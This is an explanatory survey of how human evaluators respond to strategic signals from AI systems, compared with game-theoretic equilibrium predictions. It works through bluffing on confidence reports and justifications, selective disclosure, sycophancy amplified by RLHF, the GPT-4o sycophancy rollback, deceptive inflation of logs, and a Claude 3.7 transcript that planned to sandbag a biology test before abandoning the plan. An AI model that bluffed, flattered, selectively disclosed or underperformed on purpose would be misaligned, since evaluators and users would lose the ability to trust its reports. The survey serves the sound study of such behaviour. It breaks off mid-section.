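# How Human Evaluators Respond to Strategic Signals from AI Systems, Compared with Equilibrium Predictions

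## What does it mean for an AI system to signal strategically to an evaluator?

Strategic signalling means choosing a message or display for its effect on someone who must act on it. Economists and biologists began to model it in the 1970s, starting with workers who get degrees to show employers their ability and animals that show their fitness through burdensome ornaments, such as a stag's large antlers. The standard tool is the signalling game, which *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) defines as a game between two players, only one of whom has the relevant information. The other player sees the first player's signal and acts on it.

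AI systems now often know more than the people who evaluate their work. For example, a system drafts code or a legal memo, and a person decides whether to use it. If the system gains from her approval, game theory predicts how a rational person would interpret its confidence and explanations, and experiments record what people do. A full comparison needs a strategic AI system, human evaluators and a solved equilibrium (explained below). Few studies have all three, and most of the work that defines the subject has one or two.

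### One patch, one decision

Suppose a programmer asks an AI coding agent to fix a bug in a billing program. The agent returns a patch with a stated confidence of 95% and a page of explanation. Tracing every path through the code would take her longer than writing the patch herself, so she has to approve or reject it based on what she can readily see.

In signalling-game terms, the agent is the sender and she is the evaluator (usually called the "receiver" in the literature). The sender's type is what it privately knows, here whether the patch works. That knowledge need not be certain. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a software engineer who decides, request by request, whether to delegate to a coding agent that knows only its probability of success. The signal is whatever the sender displays, here the 95%, the explanation and any test results.

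Payoffs are what each side gains. In *The Confidence Game*, the user values finished work. She pays a fee if she delegates and puts in effort worth more than the fee if she does the job herself. The agent collects the fee whenever she delegates, even if the work fails, so their interests conflict. Her belief is the probability she assigns to the agent's success. She does best to delegate when that probability exceeds a threshold set by the fee, the effort and the value of the work. For the billing patch, let the threshold be 70%.

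Bayes' rule connects the signal to the belief. Say that 60 of every 100 patches from this agent work. High confidence accompanies 90% of the working patches and 30% of the faulty ones. She therefore sees 54 working patches and 12 faulty ones with high confidence attached, and the chance that any one of them works is

0.9 × 0.6 / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.54 / 0.66 ≈ 82%.

That is above 70%, so she approves. But the result depends heavily on the 30%, which describes the sender and isn't shown on her screen. If high confidence also accompanied 90% of the faulty patches, the same calculation would give 0.54 / 0.90 = 60%, which is her initial estimate, and she should reject.

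A high-confidence signal on a faulty patch is a bluff. In the first case, the evaluator approves every high-confidence patch and so passes 12 of the 40 faulty ones, a false-positive rate of 30%, but this is not a reasoning error. Credulity means accepting signals more often than the sender's actual behaviour warrants, as she would if she still approved every high-confidence patch after the bluffing rate had risen to 90%.

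### Cheap talk, costly signals and checkable evidence

How much an evaluator can learn from a display depends on what stops a sender with a faulty patch from producing the same one. Sobel (2007) distinguishes three cases in a set of lecture slides, *Cheap Talk*. In cheap talk, the message does not directly affect anyone's payoff, so nothing stops the sender from copying it. With a costly signal, the message directly affects the sender's payoff. With verifiable information, the available messages depend on the sender's type, so some senders cannot send certain messages.

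The stated 95% is cheap talk, since the agent could have printed a higher number just as easily. Cheap talk can still carry information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) analyses a better-informed sender whose message a receiver then acts on, and shows that in equilibrium the sender reports only which of several ranges its information falls in, which is coarse but usable. This is possible because senders with different information want different responses. Sobel points out that talk conveys nothing when all senders want the same response. If wages depended only on what job applicants said, every applicant would say whatever brought the highest wage. An agent is in the applicant's position if it profits equally from the approval of good and bad patches, but not if it loses something when a bad patch is approved.

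In the standard account, education signals ability because able students find it easier. If it were equally hard for everyone, it would reveal little. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) considers an AI system's willingness to seek human input as a signal of alignment. Each intervention replaces the system's preferred action with the human's, and a badly aligned system loses more from this than a well aligned one. The paper also notes that a system could easily game a count of requests by asking only when the answer hardly matters to it.

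The page of explanation is harder to classify. Between people, a clear account of why a repair works is to some extent a costly signal, since someone who does not understand the program will struggle to write one. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) argues that AI can destroy such signals. A signal no longer distinguishes between types if those who once found it hard to produce can now do so as easily as the others, though it keeps some of its power if AI merely halves the effort for everyone. A language model can write a fluent defence of a wrong patch about as easily as of a right one, so the explanation is probably closer to cheap talk than it looks.

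Tests that the programmer can run herself belong to the third kind. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with games of verifiable disclosure, in which the sender may withhold information but may not lie. Silence then becomes informative. The sender with the best evidence shows it, the sender with the next best shows its own to avoid being mistaken for those with worse evidence, and so on. An agent that could have attached passing tests and did not therefore gives the programmer reason to doubt its work, provided that she knows such tests were possible. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that exchange their reasoning in a structured form, with the recipient verifying a limited part of it. The category also depends on the evaluator, since a citation that she will never open is cheap talk to her even if it would be easy to check.

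### Where the stake in approval comes from

A coding agent has no salary, so the claim that it gains from approval needs an account of how. One source is training on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training moves the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive what happens when the raters have a bias. Their subject is sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's stated or implied view even where it conflicts with the facts. In an idealised version of the training, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

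(old probability) × e^(βr),

where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training pressure. Take two possible replies to a user's error, one that agrees and one that corrects, equally likely at the start. If the agreeing reply earns one unit more reward and β is 1, its share rises from 50% to about 73%.

The derivation applies to any feature of an answer, so if raters prefer confident wording, training would make the wording more confident in the same way. Training has little to amplify, however, if the model almost never produces the agreeing reply to begin with.

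Distortion also arises when raters see only part of the work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses simple examples in which an agent runs commands in a user's terminal while the rater reads a log. Training can favour behaviour that makes the rater overestimate the results, which the paper calls deceptive inflation. If the rater is very sceptical, training can favour verbose logging that she would rather not have, because it keeps her from underestimating a success. This is called overjustification, and it resembles a costly signal sent to excess.

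How much of models' sycophancy comes from ratings is in dispute. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at successive training stages of three open models. Before any preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it, and preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. The rating data also look less one-sided than is usually assumed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that preferred answers are somewhat more validating on average, but often in cases where agreement was appropriate. These results do not refute the derivation, which shows the effect of biased ratings but not how biased ratings are. The three models are also small, with three to eight billion parameters. Still, the results weaken the inference that a model that flatters users learned to do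 so because raters rewarded it. It may have learned to flatter by imitating text in its earlier training, where its effect on raters played no part.

Rewards for use and engagement, such as the fee in *The Confidence Game*, are a more direct source. In a real case in April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, as the company acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, was that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports a similar danger in the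 laboratory, where training on simulated user feedback led to harmful, targeted behaviour. Neither OpenAI's account nor the laboratory study compares users' responses with an equilibrium.

Finally, a model may reason about being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an early transcript from Anthropic's Claude 3.7. The documentation given to the model stated that a high biology score would prevent its deployment. Its written reasoning first contained a plan to stay below the 50% threshold by giving some wrong answers, then dropped the plan on the ground that the exercise looked like a test of ethical behaviour. The model submitted correct answers. The plan would have made the model look less capable than it was, so a strategic signal can understate ability as well as exaggerate it.

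### Strategy without intent, and error without strategy

Only the last of these sources involves anything like deliberation. Kovařík and colleagues compare signaling without deliberation to weeds that came to resemble crops because farmers pulled up the ones that did not. The weeds had no plan, but the resemblance exists because of its effect on the farmer. They also describe a simulated robot hand trained from human feedback to grasp an object. Training instead produced a motion that only looked like a grasp to the people rating it. Whether a system deliberates makes little difference to an evaluator, because selection for approval produces the displays that a calculating sender would have chosen.

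It does not follow that every confident wrong answer is a bluff. The agent may have had no private indication that the patch was faulty, and then it made an honest error. Or its confidence may be miscalibrated, so that "95%" accompanies patches that work 75% of the time, whoever is reading and whatever hangs on the answer. The programmer can correct for that as she would for a scale that reads heavy, by keeping a record. A strategic sender is more awkward, because its signals shift once evaluators change how they respond. (If the strategy comes from training, the shift may have to wait for the next round of training, and until then the two look much alike.)

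The evaluator can't tell from one wrong answer which of these she has met. She could learn more by holding the sender's knowledge fixed and varying what it gains from approval. Arghal and colleagues come close to this by telling a language model its true probability of success. If the model then reports a different probability, the reason must be its incentives rather than ignorance of its own ability. Their study has an AI sender and a solved equilibrium, but the user in their model is an ideal Bayesian. Shapira and colleagues make a similar distinction when they exclude competency failures, which are errors a model would make even if the user had expressed no opinion.

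The distinction between error and strategy also separates an evaluator's domain expertise from her strategic expertise. Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject being judged. A programmer who knows billing systems might notice an unhandled case and put the patch's chances at 20% before seeing the confidence figure. With the original bluffing rate of 30%, the high-confidence signal then raises her estimate only to 43%. Strategic expertise is skill at inferring what a sender with a stake would say, and it bears on the bluffing rate. Someone can have either skill without the other. In *Keeping Agents Honest*, Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026) stress the role of user expertise in reducing over-reliance and making verification efficient, which is closer to domain expertise. The "AI literacy" in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026), meaning what the human knows about the AI system,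 is closer to strategic expertise.

### Equilibrium

A strategically expert evaluator considers what the sender would do, but that depends on how she responds. Game theorists resolve this circularity with perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a set of strategies and beliefs in which neither side gains by changing only its own strategy, and beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. The rule does not apply to signals that are never sent in equilibrium, so what an evaluator would conclude from one is to some extent open. This is one reason a single game can have many equilibria.

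In a separating equilibrium, each type sends a different signal and the evaluator learns the type exactly, as she would if working patches always came with passing tests and faulty ones never did. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same signal, so if every patch is marked "95%", her belief stays at the 60% she began with. In a partly separating equilibrium, working patches carry high confidence and faulty ones sometimes do too, so the signal raises her belief without making her certain.

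The 82% in the billing example looks like a partly separating outcome, but the rates behind it are not an equilibrium. If the programmer approves every high-confidence patch and the agent faces no penalty for bluffing, the agent gains by bluffing on every faulty patch, so its bluffing rate would not stay at 30%.

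## What does game theory predict that the evaluator will do?

Equilibrium analysis solves for the bluffing rate and the evaluator's response together, and a small example can be solved by hand. The results describe models in which an idealised sender replaces the AI system and an idealised evaluator replaces the person. They provide only the solved equilibrium, which is one of the three elements of a full comparison.

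Suppose an AI system produces an answer that is correct with probability 0.5. The AI knows whether the answer is correct, but the evaluator does not. The evaluator gains 1 if she accepts a correct answer, loses 2 if she accepts a wrong one, and gets 0 if she rejects. The AI gains 1 if she accepts, whether or not the answer is correct. If she believes the answer is correct with probability p, her expected gain from accepting is p − 2(1 − p), which is zero when p is 2/3. She therefore accepts when p is above 2/3, rejects when it is below, and is indifferent at 2/3. If she has no information beyond the initial probability of 0.5, she rejects.

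### Cheap talk

Suppose the AI can attach a remark that has no direct effect on its payoff, such as "I have checked this carefully". If one remark led to acceptance more often than another, the AI would do best to use it for both correct and wrong answers. So in equilibrium, every remark the AI uses must lead to acceptance equally often. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) states this as a general property of senders whose preferences do not depend on what they know.

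In the example, that chance is zero. The evaluator's beliefs after the different remarks must average 0.5, so at least one remark leaves her at 0.5 or lower, where she is certain to reject. She must then reject after all the others too. The outcome is the same as in what economists call a "babbling" equilibrium, where the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them.

Giving the evaluator a finer scale of responses would not make the messages informative. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) models an official who advises a politician. The politician can choose any level of action, and the official always prefers a higher one. If they interact only once, the only equilibria are babbling ones, in which the politician learns nothing from the advice and picks the level that looked best beforehand.

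Both sides would do better if the AI could only report honestly. The evaluator would then accept the correct half of the answers, and each side would average 0.5 per answer instead of 0. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) shows that with a sender of this kind, cheap talk is efficient only when the sender gets its favourite response for certain. Here, that would require the evaluator to accept every answer, which she won't do at a prior of 0.5.

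### When a bluff costs something

Suppose next that the AI can attach a worked justification. Doing so reduces its payoff by 0.2 if the answer is correct and by 0.6 if the answer is wrong, perhaps because a plausible defence of a wrong answer takes more computation. The evaluator sees whether there is a justification but can't tell from reading it whether the answer is right.

Full separation, in which the AI justifies only its correct answers, is not an equilibrium with these payoffs. The evaluator would accept every justified answer, so the AI could gain 1 by giving up 0.6 to justify a wrong one. Justifying every answer is not an equilibrium either, because the evaluator's belief that an answer is correct would stay at 0.5, she would reject it, and the AI would gain nothing from justifying it. That leaves an equilibrium in which the AI justifies all its correct answers and a fraction q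 of its wrong ones, and the evaluator accepts justified answers with probability a.

The AI will bluff on some wrong answers and not others only if both courses pay the same. A wrong answer without a justification earns 0, because in this equilibrium all unjustified answers are wrong and she rejects them. A bluff earns a − 0.6. So

a − 0.6 = 0, which gives a = 0.6.

She will accept some justified answers and reject others only if she is indifferent, which requires a belief of exactly 2/3:

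0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5q) = 2/3, which gives q = 0.5.

When its answer is correct, the AI earns 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 by justifying it, so it always does. Neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

Out of 100 answers, the AI justifies 75, 50 of them correct and 25 wrong. The evaluator accepts 45 of these, 30 correct and 15 wrong. Her gains from the correct answers equal her losses from the wrong ones, so she is no better off than if she had rejected everything. The justifications benefit only the AI, and only when its answers are correct.

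She would also break even by accepting all 75 if the AI kept bluffing half the time. But if she always accepted, every bluff would bring the AI a profit of 0.4, so it would bluff more often. Her occasional rejections keep the bluffing rate down, although she gains nothing from any one of them.

Because the evaluator is indifferent between accepting and rejecting a justified answer, neither choice is a mistake, and the theory predicts only how often evaluators accept. The 60% rate could come from each evaluator accepting 60% of the time, or from 60% of evaluators always accepting and the rest always rejecting.

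In equilibrium, making bluffing easier lowers the evaluator's acceptance rate but doesn't change how often the AI bluffs. Suppose a better language model reduces the payoff lost by defending a wrong answer from 0.6 to 0.3. The bluffing rate stays at one half because it depends on the evaluator's payoffs, which have not changed. Her acceptance rate falls to 30%, the level at which a bluff again has an expected payoff of zero. If the AI's loss stays at 0.6 but the evaluator loses 4 instead of 2 by accepting a wrong answer, her threshold rises to 0.8 and the bluffing rate falls to a quarter, while she still accepts 60% of justified answers.

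| | Bluff costs 0.6 | Bluff costs 0.3 | Bluff costs 0.6, wrong acceptance costs her 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that carry a justification | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Justified answers that are correct | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| Justified answers she accepts | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Correct answers she accepts | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Wrong answers she accepts | 30% | 15% | 15% |

The middle column is a hard test for people because acceptance should halve even though justified answers are as reliable as before. An evaluator who tracks the accuracy of those answers sees no reason to change. In equilibrium, the false-positive rate also halves, and the harm from easier bluffing falls on correct answers, 70% of which the evaluator now rejects.

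*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) presents a model with nearly the same numbers. A professor writes a recommendation letter for a student who is equally likely to be strong or typical, and the employer's payoffs are 1, −2 and 0, as in the example. Writing a strong letter lowers the professor's payoff by 4. A hire raises it by 10 if the student is strong and by 6 if she is typical, so the effort of writing the letter offsets a smaller share of his gain when the student is strong.

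In the equilibrium with informative letters, half of the typical students get strong letters, and the employer hires two thirds of the students who present one. When an AI assistant cuts the cost of a strong letter from 4 to 1, half of the typical students still get strong letters, but the employer hires only one in six of the students who present one. The professor's average payoff falls from 4/3 to 1/3. He would be better off without the assistant, but he has no way to convince the employer that he did not use it. In this model, a human sender uses the AI as a writing aid, but the arithmetic would be the same for an AI that wrote on its own behalf.

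### An equilibrium without justifications

The example has another equilibrium, in which the AI never justifies its answers and the evaluator rejects them all. If a justified answer did appear, she would think it as likely to be wrong as right and reject it too, so the AI has no reason to justify its answers. Immorlica and colleagues find the same kind of equilibrium in the letter game, where the employer may ignore all letters.

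This equilibrium depends on the evaluator's belief about a signal that the AI never sends, and Bayes' rule does not determine that belief. Kreps and Sobel (1994), in *Signalling*, describe the receiver in such equilibria as one who "threatens with beliefs". Game theorists have therefore proposed tests, called refinements, to judge which beliefs about unused signals are reasonable.

The best-known refinement is the intuitive criterion, which Cho and Kreps set out in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987). When an unexpected signal arrives, the receiver should rule out any type of sender that could not have gained by sending it, however she responded. The equilibrium fails if some remaining type would then be sure to gain from sending the signal. In the example, the criterion rules out no type. An AI with a wrong answer gets 0 in this equilibrium, but would get 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 if the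 evaluator were certain to accept its answer with a justification. Because this AI could have gained, the evaluator may still suspect that the answer is wrong, and the equilibrium survives.

Condition D1 is stricter. It compares how wide a range of responses would make the signal worthwhile for each type, and it lets the receiver suspect only the type with the widest range. A justification pays for a correct answer if the chance of acceptance is above 0.2 and for a wrong one only if it is above 0.6. Every response that would tempt an AI with a wrong answer would therefore also tempt one with a correct answer, and some responses would tempt only the latter. D1 tells the evaluator to conclude that the answer is correct. She then accepts, the AI gains 0.8 by justifying a correct answer, and the equilibrium collapses. (In Sobel's survey, the definition compares definite responses only. In an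 accept-or-reject problem, the one favourable response tempts both types, so the comparison has to run over probabilities of acceptance.)

*Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games* (Banks and Sobel, 1987) proposes divinity, which lies between the two. Divinity requires only that a surprise justification not lower the odds the evaluator assigns to the type with more to gain from it. Her belief that she faces that type must then be at least 0.5. She can hold such a belief and still reject, so the equilibrium also survives divinity.

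D1 is open to dispute. Kreps and Sobel report a criticism that applies to the whole family of tests. The tests assume that a sender weighs a deviation against the equilibrium payoffs, but if the equilibrium is itself doubtful, nobody can count on those payoffs. D1 also requires the evaluator to work out which sender had most to gain from something that no sender was supposed to do, and people who reason only a step or two ahead may never manage this. For these costs, then, theory leaves two predictions. An evaluator who rejects the first justified answer she sees violates D1 but not equilibrium. Once justified answers arrive regularly, she has data about them, and equilibrium no longer allows her to reject them because of beliefs that the data contradict.

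### Longer justifications

The AI in the example can offer only one kind of justification. In Spence's model of education, the founding model of the field, a worker can choose how much schooling to get, and having that choice changes the result.

Suppose the AI can write a justification of any length, at a cost per page of 0.2 for a correct answer and 0.6 for a wrong one. The evaluator can now require two pages. Two pages would cost the AI 1.2 for a wrong answer, which is more than acceptance is worth, but only 0.4 for a correct one. The AI therefore writes two pages when its answer is correct and none when it is wrong, so the evaluator always learns which it is. Her average payoff rises from 0 to 0.5. This works because an extra page always costs more when the answer is wrong, a property called single crossing.

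Two pages is only one possible standard. Any required length from 5/3 pages to five pages separates AIs with correct answers from those with wrong ones, though five pages uses up the AI's entire gain. The refinements narrow this range. Suppose the standard is four pages and the AI sends two. An AI with a wrong answer could not have gained from sending two pages, however the evaluator responded, so the intuitive criterion requires the evaluator to accept. The same argument rules out every standard above the minimum, as well as the equilibrium without justifications and the one with 60% acceptance. Only the shortest justification that deters a bluff remains, and it uses up one third of the AI's gain from each correct answer. Sobel gives the general result that a standard signalling game has exactly one separating outcome that satisfies D1.

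He also finds it odd that the required length depends on which types exist but not on how common they are. If only one answer in a thousand were wrong, the AI would still have to write 5/3 pages for each of the other 999, though an evaluator with that prior would accept every answer unread. He suggests that when bad types are that rare, an equilibrium in which every type sends the same low-effort signal may be more plausible, and some other refinements select it.

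The prediction of 60% applies when the evaluator faces a fixed kind of justification. An evaluator who can set a higher standard may do much better, but only if longer justifications are harder to produce when the answer is wrong, which is doubtful for text from a language model.

### Checkable proof and silence

The study of verifiable disclosure began with papers by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, as *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* notes. They showed that concealment unravels from the top down, as senders with the best information disclose it, then those with the next best, until all the information is out. Sobel gives the example of a pianist, who can prove by playing that she has at least a certain skill but can't prove that she has no more, since she might be playing badly on purpose. Unravelling requires only the first kind of proof, because every sender wants to look better.

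The result assumes that any sender who deserves a better response can prove it. Often some correct answers have no ready proof. Change the example so that 80% of answers are correct. Suppose the AI has a proof that the evaluator can check for 70% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones, and shows it whenever it has it. In 100 answers, 56 then come with proof. The other 44 consist of 24 correct answers that have none and 20 wrong ones. Her belief when she sees no proof is

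(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.44 ≈ 0.55.

The chance that an unproved answer is correct is below 2/3, so the evaluator should reject it, even though most of the answers she rejects are correct. An evaluator who ignores the missing proof still puts the chance at 0.8 and accepts. On the 44 unproved answers she gains 24 and loses 40, which cuts her total from 56 to 40. She makes this mistake without being told anything false, because she overlooks that the AI would have shown a proof if it had one.

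The calculation depends on how often the AI shows the proofs it has. If it shows fewer than about 71% of them, an answer without proof is still more than 2/3 likely to be correct, and the evaluator should accept it. The AI then gains nothing by showing more proofs, because she accepts either way, so this is also an equilibrium. It exists because she can only accept or reject, and so responds the same way whether she thinks an answer is 70% or 100% likely to be correct. In Grossman and Milgrom's setting, a better sender always gets a better response.

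The effort of showing a proof, even if small, could strongly affect which of the two equilibria occurs. If showing a proof takes no effort and there is any chance that the evaluator will reject an answer without one, the AI does better to show it. If it takes a little effort and she accepts regardless, the AI does better to leave it out. An evaluator who accepts an unproved answer may therefore be naive, or she may have correctly judged that this AI rarely shows proofs, and we can't tell which from her decision alone.

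Selective disclosure can make accurate information worthless. In another model by Immorlica and colleagues, a user may buy a product with two features, each equally likely to be good or bad. If she buys, she gains 2 if both features are good and loses 1 otherwise, so without advice she doesn't buy. Her AI adviser knows both features and may truthfully report one. It is rewarded for how helpful its message looks at the time, so it reports a good feature whenever there is one.

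A user who takes the report at face value assumes the other feature has an even chance of being good and expects to gain 0.5. But the adviser would report a good feature in three of the four possible cases, and both features are good in only one of those three, so the user's true expected gain is (1/3 × 2) − (2/3 × 1) = 0. If the adviser always reported the first feature instead, good or bad, the user would gain 0.25 on average, so the loss comes entirely from the adviser choosing which true fact to report.

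### A sender that commits in advance

In all these games, the AI picks its signal after it knows whether the answer is correct. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) study a sender who must commit beforehand to a rule for revealing information. In their example, a prosecutor decides what investigation to run and must by law report the full result. He always wants a conviction. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she knows that 30% of defendants are guilty.

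The prosecutor's best investigation implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Of 100 defendants, it implicates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge then believes each implicated defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts all 60. She does this even though she knows he designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

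In the running example, with the prior back at 0.5, let the AI commit to a rule that labels every correct answer "verified" and half of the wrong ones too. The label costs nothing. The evaluator's belief on seeing it is 2/3, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that a receiver who is indifferent does what the sender prefers. She accepts every labelled answer, 75 in 100. (The assumption about ties does little work, since with a bluffing rate of 49% she would strictly prefer to accept.)

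The bluffing rate is the same as in the game with costly justifications, where the evaluator accepted only 60% of what she saw. But a committed AI can't bluff more in response to her trust, so she doesn't need to limit its bluffing by rejecting some of what she sees. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* compares commitment with cheap talk on a graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief. In the example, the graph is a step: the payoff is 0 for beliefs below 2/3 and 1 for beliefs of 2/3 or more. With commitment, the AI can reach the straight line from the origin to the top of the step, which gives it a payoff of 0.75 at a belief of 0.5. Under cheap talk, its payoff at that belief is 0.

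Which case fits a real AI system is a matter of judgement. A deployed model with fixed weights and an error rate that anyone can measure resembles the prosecutor. A model that its developer keeps retraining on user approval isn't committed to anything, and evaluators' trust today shapes what it does after the next update. The distinction matters for any test of human behaviour because, for the same record of signals and errors, game theory predicts 60% acceptance in one case and 100% in the other.

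### Partly shared interests

An AI that gains from every acceptance is an extreme case. Often the sender's interests are closer to the evaluator's, as when an AI gains from approval but also loses something if she relies on bad work. Crawford and Sobel analysed this case of partly aligned interests.

Suppose the evaluator decides how heavily to rely on a draft, on a scale from 0 to 1. The draft's quality is equally likely to lie anywhere on the same scale, and the AI knows what the quality is. The evaluator wants her reliance to match the quality, while the AI wants her reliance to be 0.1 higher than the quality. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between her actual reliance and the level that side wants.

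Exact reports of quality aren't credible in equilibrium, because if the evaluator believed them, an AI with a draft of quality 0.5 would report 0.6. In the most informative equilibrium, the AI instead gives a coarse report, saying "weak" when quality is below 0.3 and "good" when it is above. The evaluator sets her reliance to the average quality in the reported range, which is 0.15 for "weak" and 0.65 for "good". With a draft of quality 0.2, the AI's ideal reliance is 0.3. It could exaggerate only by saying "good", which would raise her reliance to 0.65. Since 0.15 is closer to its ideal, it does best to admit that the draft is weak. The boundary is at 0.3 because the AI's ideal there is 0.4, halfway between the two responses, which leaves it indifferent between the two reports.

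The number of ranges depends on the gap between the two ideals. With a gap of 0.04 there can be as many as four ranges, and with a gap of 0.25 or more there is only babbling. Sobel and Crawford show that under certain conditions the evaluator does better as the gap narrows, if both sides settle on the most informative equilibrium. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the proof of the central theorem and supplies a correct proof, so the theorem still holds. However, Kamenica and Gentzkow find that with commitment, bringing the two sides' preferences closer together sometimes reduces how much the sender reveals.

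Multiple equilibria are harder to rule out here than in the game with justifications. Babbling is always an equilibrium of a cheap-talk game, however close the interests, and there is also an equilibrium for every number of ranges up to the maximum. Sobel explains that D1 and related refinements do not help, because they restrict beliefs about unused signals, and any cheap-talk equilibrium has a version with the same outcome in which every message is used. Farrell's proposal takes messages literally when their literal meaning would be credible, but it rejects every equilibrium in the standard version of this model. Kartik's condition is more useful. It requires that the lowest type of sender not prefer to have its type known, and Chen, Kartik and Sobel show that only the most informative equilibrium meets it in the leading examples.

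The theory therefore allows an evaluator of AI drafts either to ignore the word "good" or to take it to mean an expected quality of 0.65. It rules out taking an exact figure from the AI at face value.

### An adviser that may be misaligned

Every prediction so far assumes that the evaluator knows what the sender gains and loses, but she may not know this about an AI system. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) drops the assumption. In its model, an adviser reports its belief truthfully with a known probability and otherwise may send any message. The evaluator chooses the response rule with the highest average payoff she can guarantee, whatever a misaligned adviser does. This rule is more advice for a cautious evaluator than a forecast of her behavior, although it is also an equilibrium strategy in a game against an adviser that tries to hurt her.

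The user's best rule is to take reports inside a "trust region" at face value and replace any report outside it with the nearest one inside. Which report counts as nearest depends on how bad different errors would be for her. If the question is whether a statement is true or false, and her choices are fine-grained enough for every bit of information to matter, the trust region is an interval around her prior. When the probability that the adviser is aligned is one half or less, the interval contains only her prior.

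Dworczak and Smolin consider a doctor who combines an AI's reading of a scan with her own impression to decide whether to order more tests. With even prior odds and equal stakes on both sides, their formula gives a region from about 0.24 to 0.76 when the AI is 90% likely to be aligned. If the AI reports a 99% chance of disease, she should treat it as 76%. She then orders the tests unless her own evidence, taken alone, puts the chance below 24%. When the AI is only 75% likely to be aligned, the region narrows to between 0.36 and 0.64.

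Here, the evaluator takes moderate reports at face value and discounts extreme ones, because those are the reports a hostile adviser would most like her to believe. This is close to the reverse of Crawford and Sobel's result, in which a small known bias makes reports imprecise across the whole range.

An evaluator who can only accept or reject, and has no information of her own, has no room for such gradations. Her best rule is to trust everything or nothing. In the running example, an AI that reports the truth earns her 0.5 per answer. The worst possible AI would call every wrong answer correct and every correct answer wrong, and following it would cost her 1 per answer. She should follow the advice only if

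0.5α − 1 × (1 − α) > 0,

where α is the probability that the AI is aligned, so α must exceed 2/3. If she knew that a misaligned AI would merely promote itself and call every answer correct, she would lose only 0.5 per answer by following it, and an α of one half would be enough. Between one half and two thirds, her decision turns on whether she thinks she knows what a misaligned AI would be after.

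## Do AI systems send the signals that the theory predicts?

An evaluator's equilibrium strategy is her best response to a sender that plays its own equilibrium strategy, but it may be a mistake against any other sender. In the game with costly justifications, the AI bluffs on half of its wrong answers and the evaluator accepts 60% of the justified ones. Suppose the AI instead bluffs on only a fifth of its wrong answers. Of 100 answers, 50 correct and 10 wrong then carry a justification. She would gain 50 − 20 = 30 by accepting them all, but gains only 18 on average by accepting 60%. If the AI bluffs on four fifths, she loses 18 on average by accepting 60%, and should reject everything. To judge whether people respond well to an AI's signals, we therefore need to know what signals it sends.

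### The Confidence Game

Arghal and colleagues study this with a two-round game between an AI agent and a user. In their experiment, each task is worth 1 to the user. She can do it herself, which takes effort worth 0.5 and always succeeds, or delegate it for a fee of 0.1, which the agent keeps even if it fails. Delegating is her better choice when the chance of success is above 60%. The agent sees whether the task is easy for it (an 85% chance of success) or hard (15%), then reports either high or low confidence.

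The user is unsure about the agent's honesty and ability. An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most in fees. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20% easy. The user revises both beliefs after each round, but she has to delegate a task to see whether the agent succeeds. An agent that expects to fail can therefore protect its reputation by reporting low confidence and leaving the task to her.

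In the last round, the agent has no reputation left to protect, so if the user delegates only after high reports, a strategic agent reports high confidence whatever the task. In the first round, honest reporting can't be an equilibrium unless the reports make no difference to what the agent earns. If the user expected every agent to tell the truth, she would take a high report to mean an easy task and attribute any failure to bad luck, since 15% of easy tasks fail anyway. A strategic agent with a hard task could then report high confidence, collect the fee and lose no trust when it failed.

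How often the agent bluffs in the first round depends on how a failure would affect the user's trust. Arghal and colleagues consider users who would delegate after a high report even if every strategic agent always sent one, and divide these users' beliefs into three regions.

Trust is *robust* if it survives a failure. A user who is 90% sure that the agent is honest and 90% sure that it is capable expects success after 83% of high reports. After one failure, she still puts the chance of success after the next high report at 78%. The agent loses nothing by bluffing here, so in equilibrium it bluffs on every hard task.

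Trust is *fragile* if it survives a success but not a failure. A user who puts both chances at 50% starts with an estimate of 62%, which a failure lowers to 45%. A bluff now earns the agent a fee, but with 85% probability it costs the agent the next one. If the agent gives the current round a weight of δ and the next a weight of 1 − δ, bluffing on every hard task pays when

δ > 0.85 × (1 − δ), which means δ above about 0.46.

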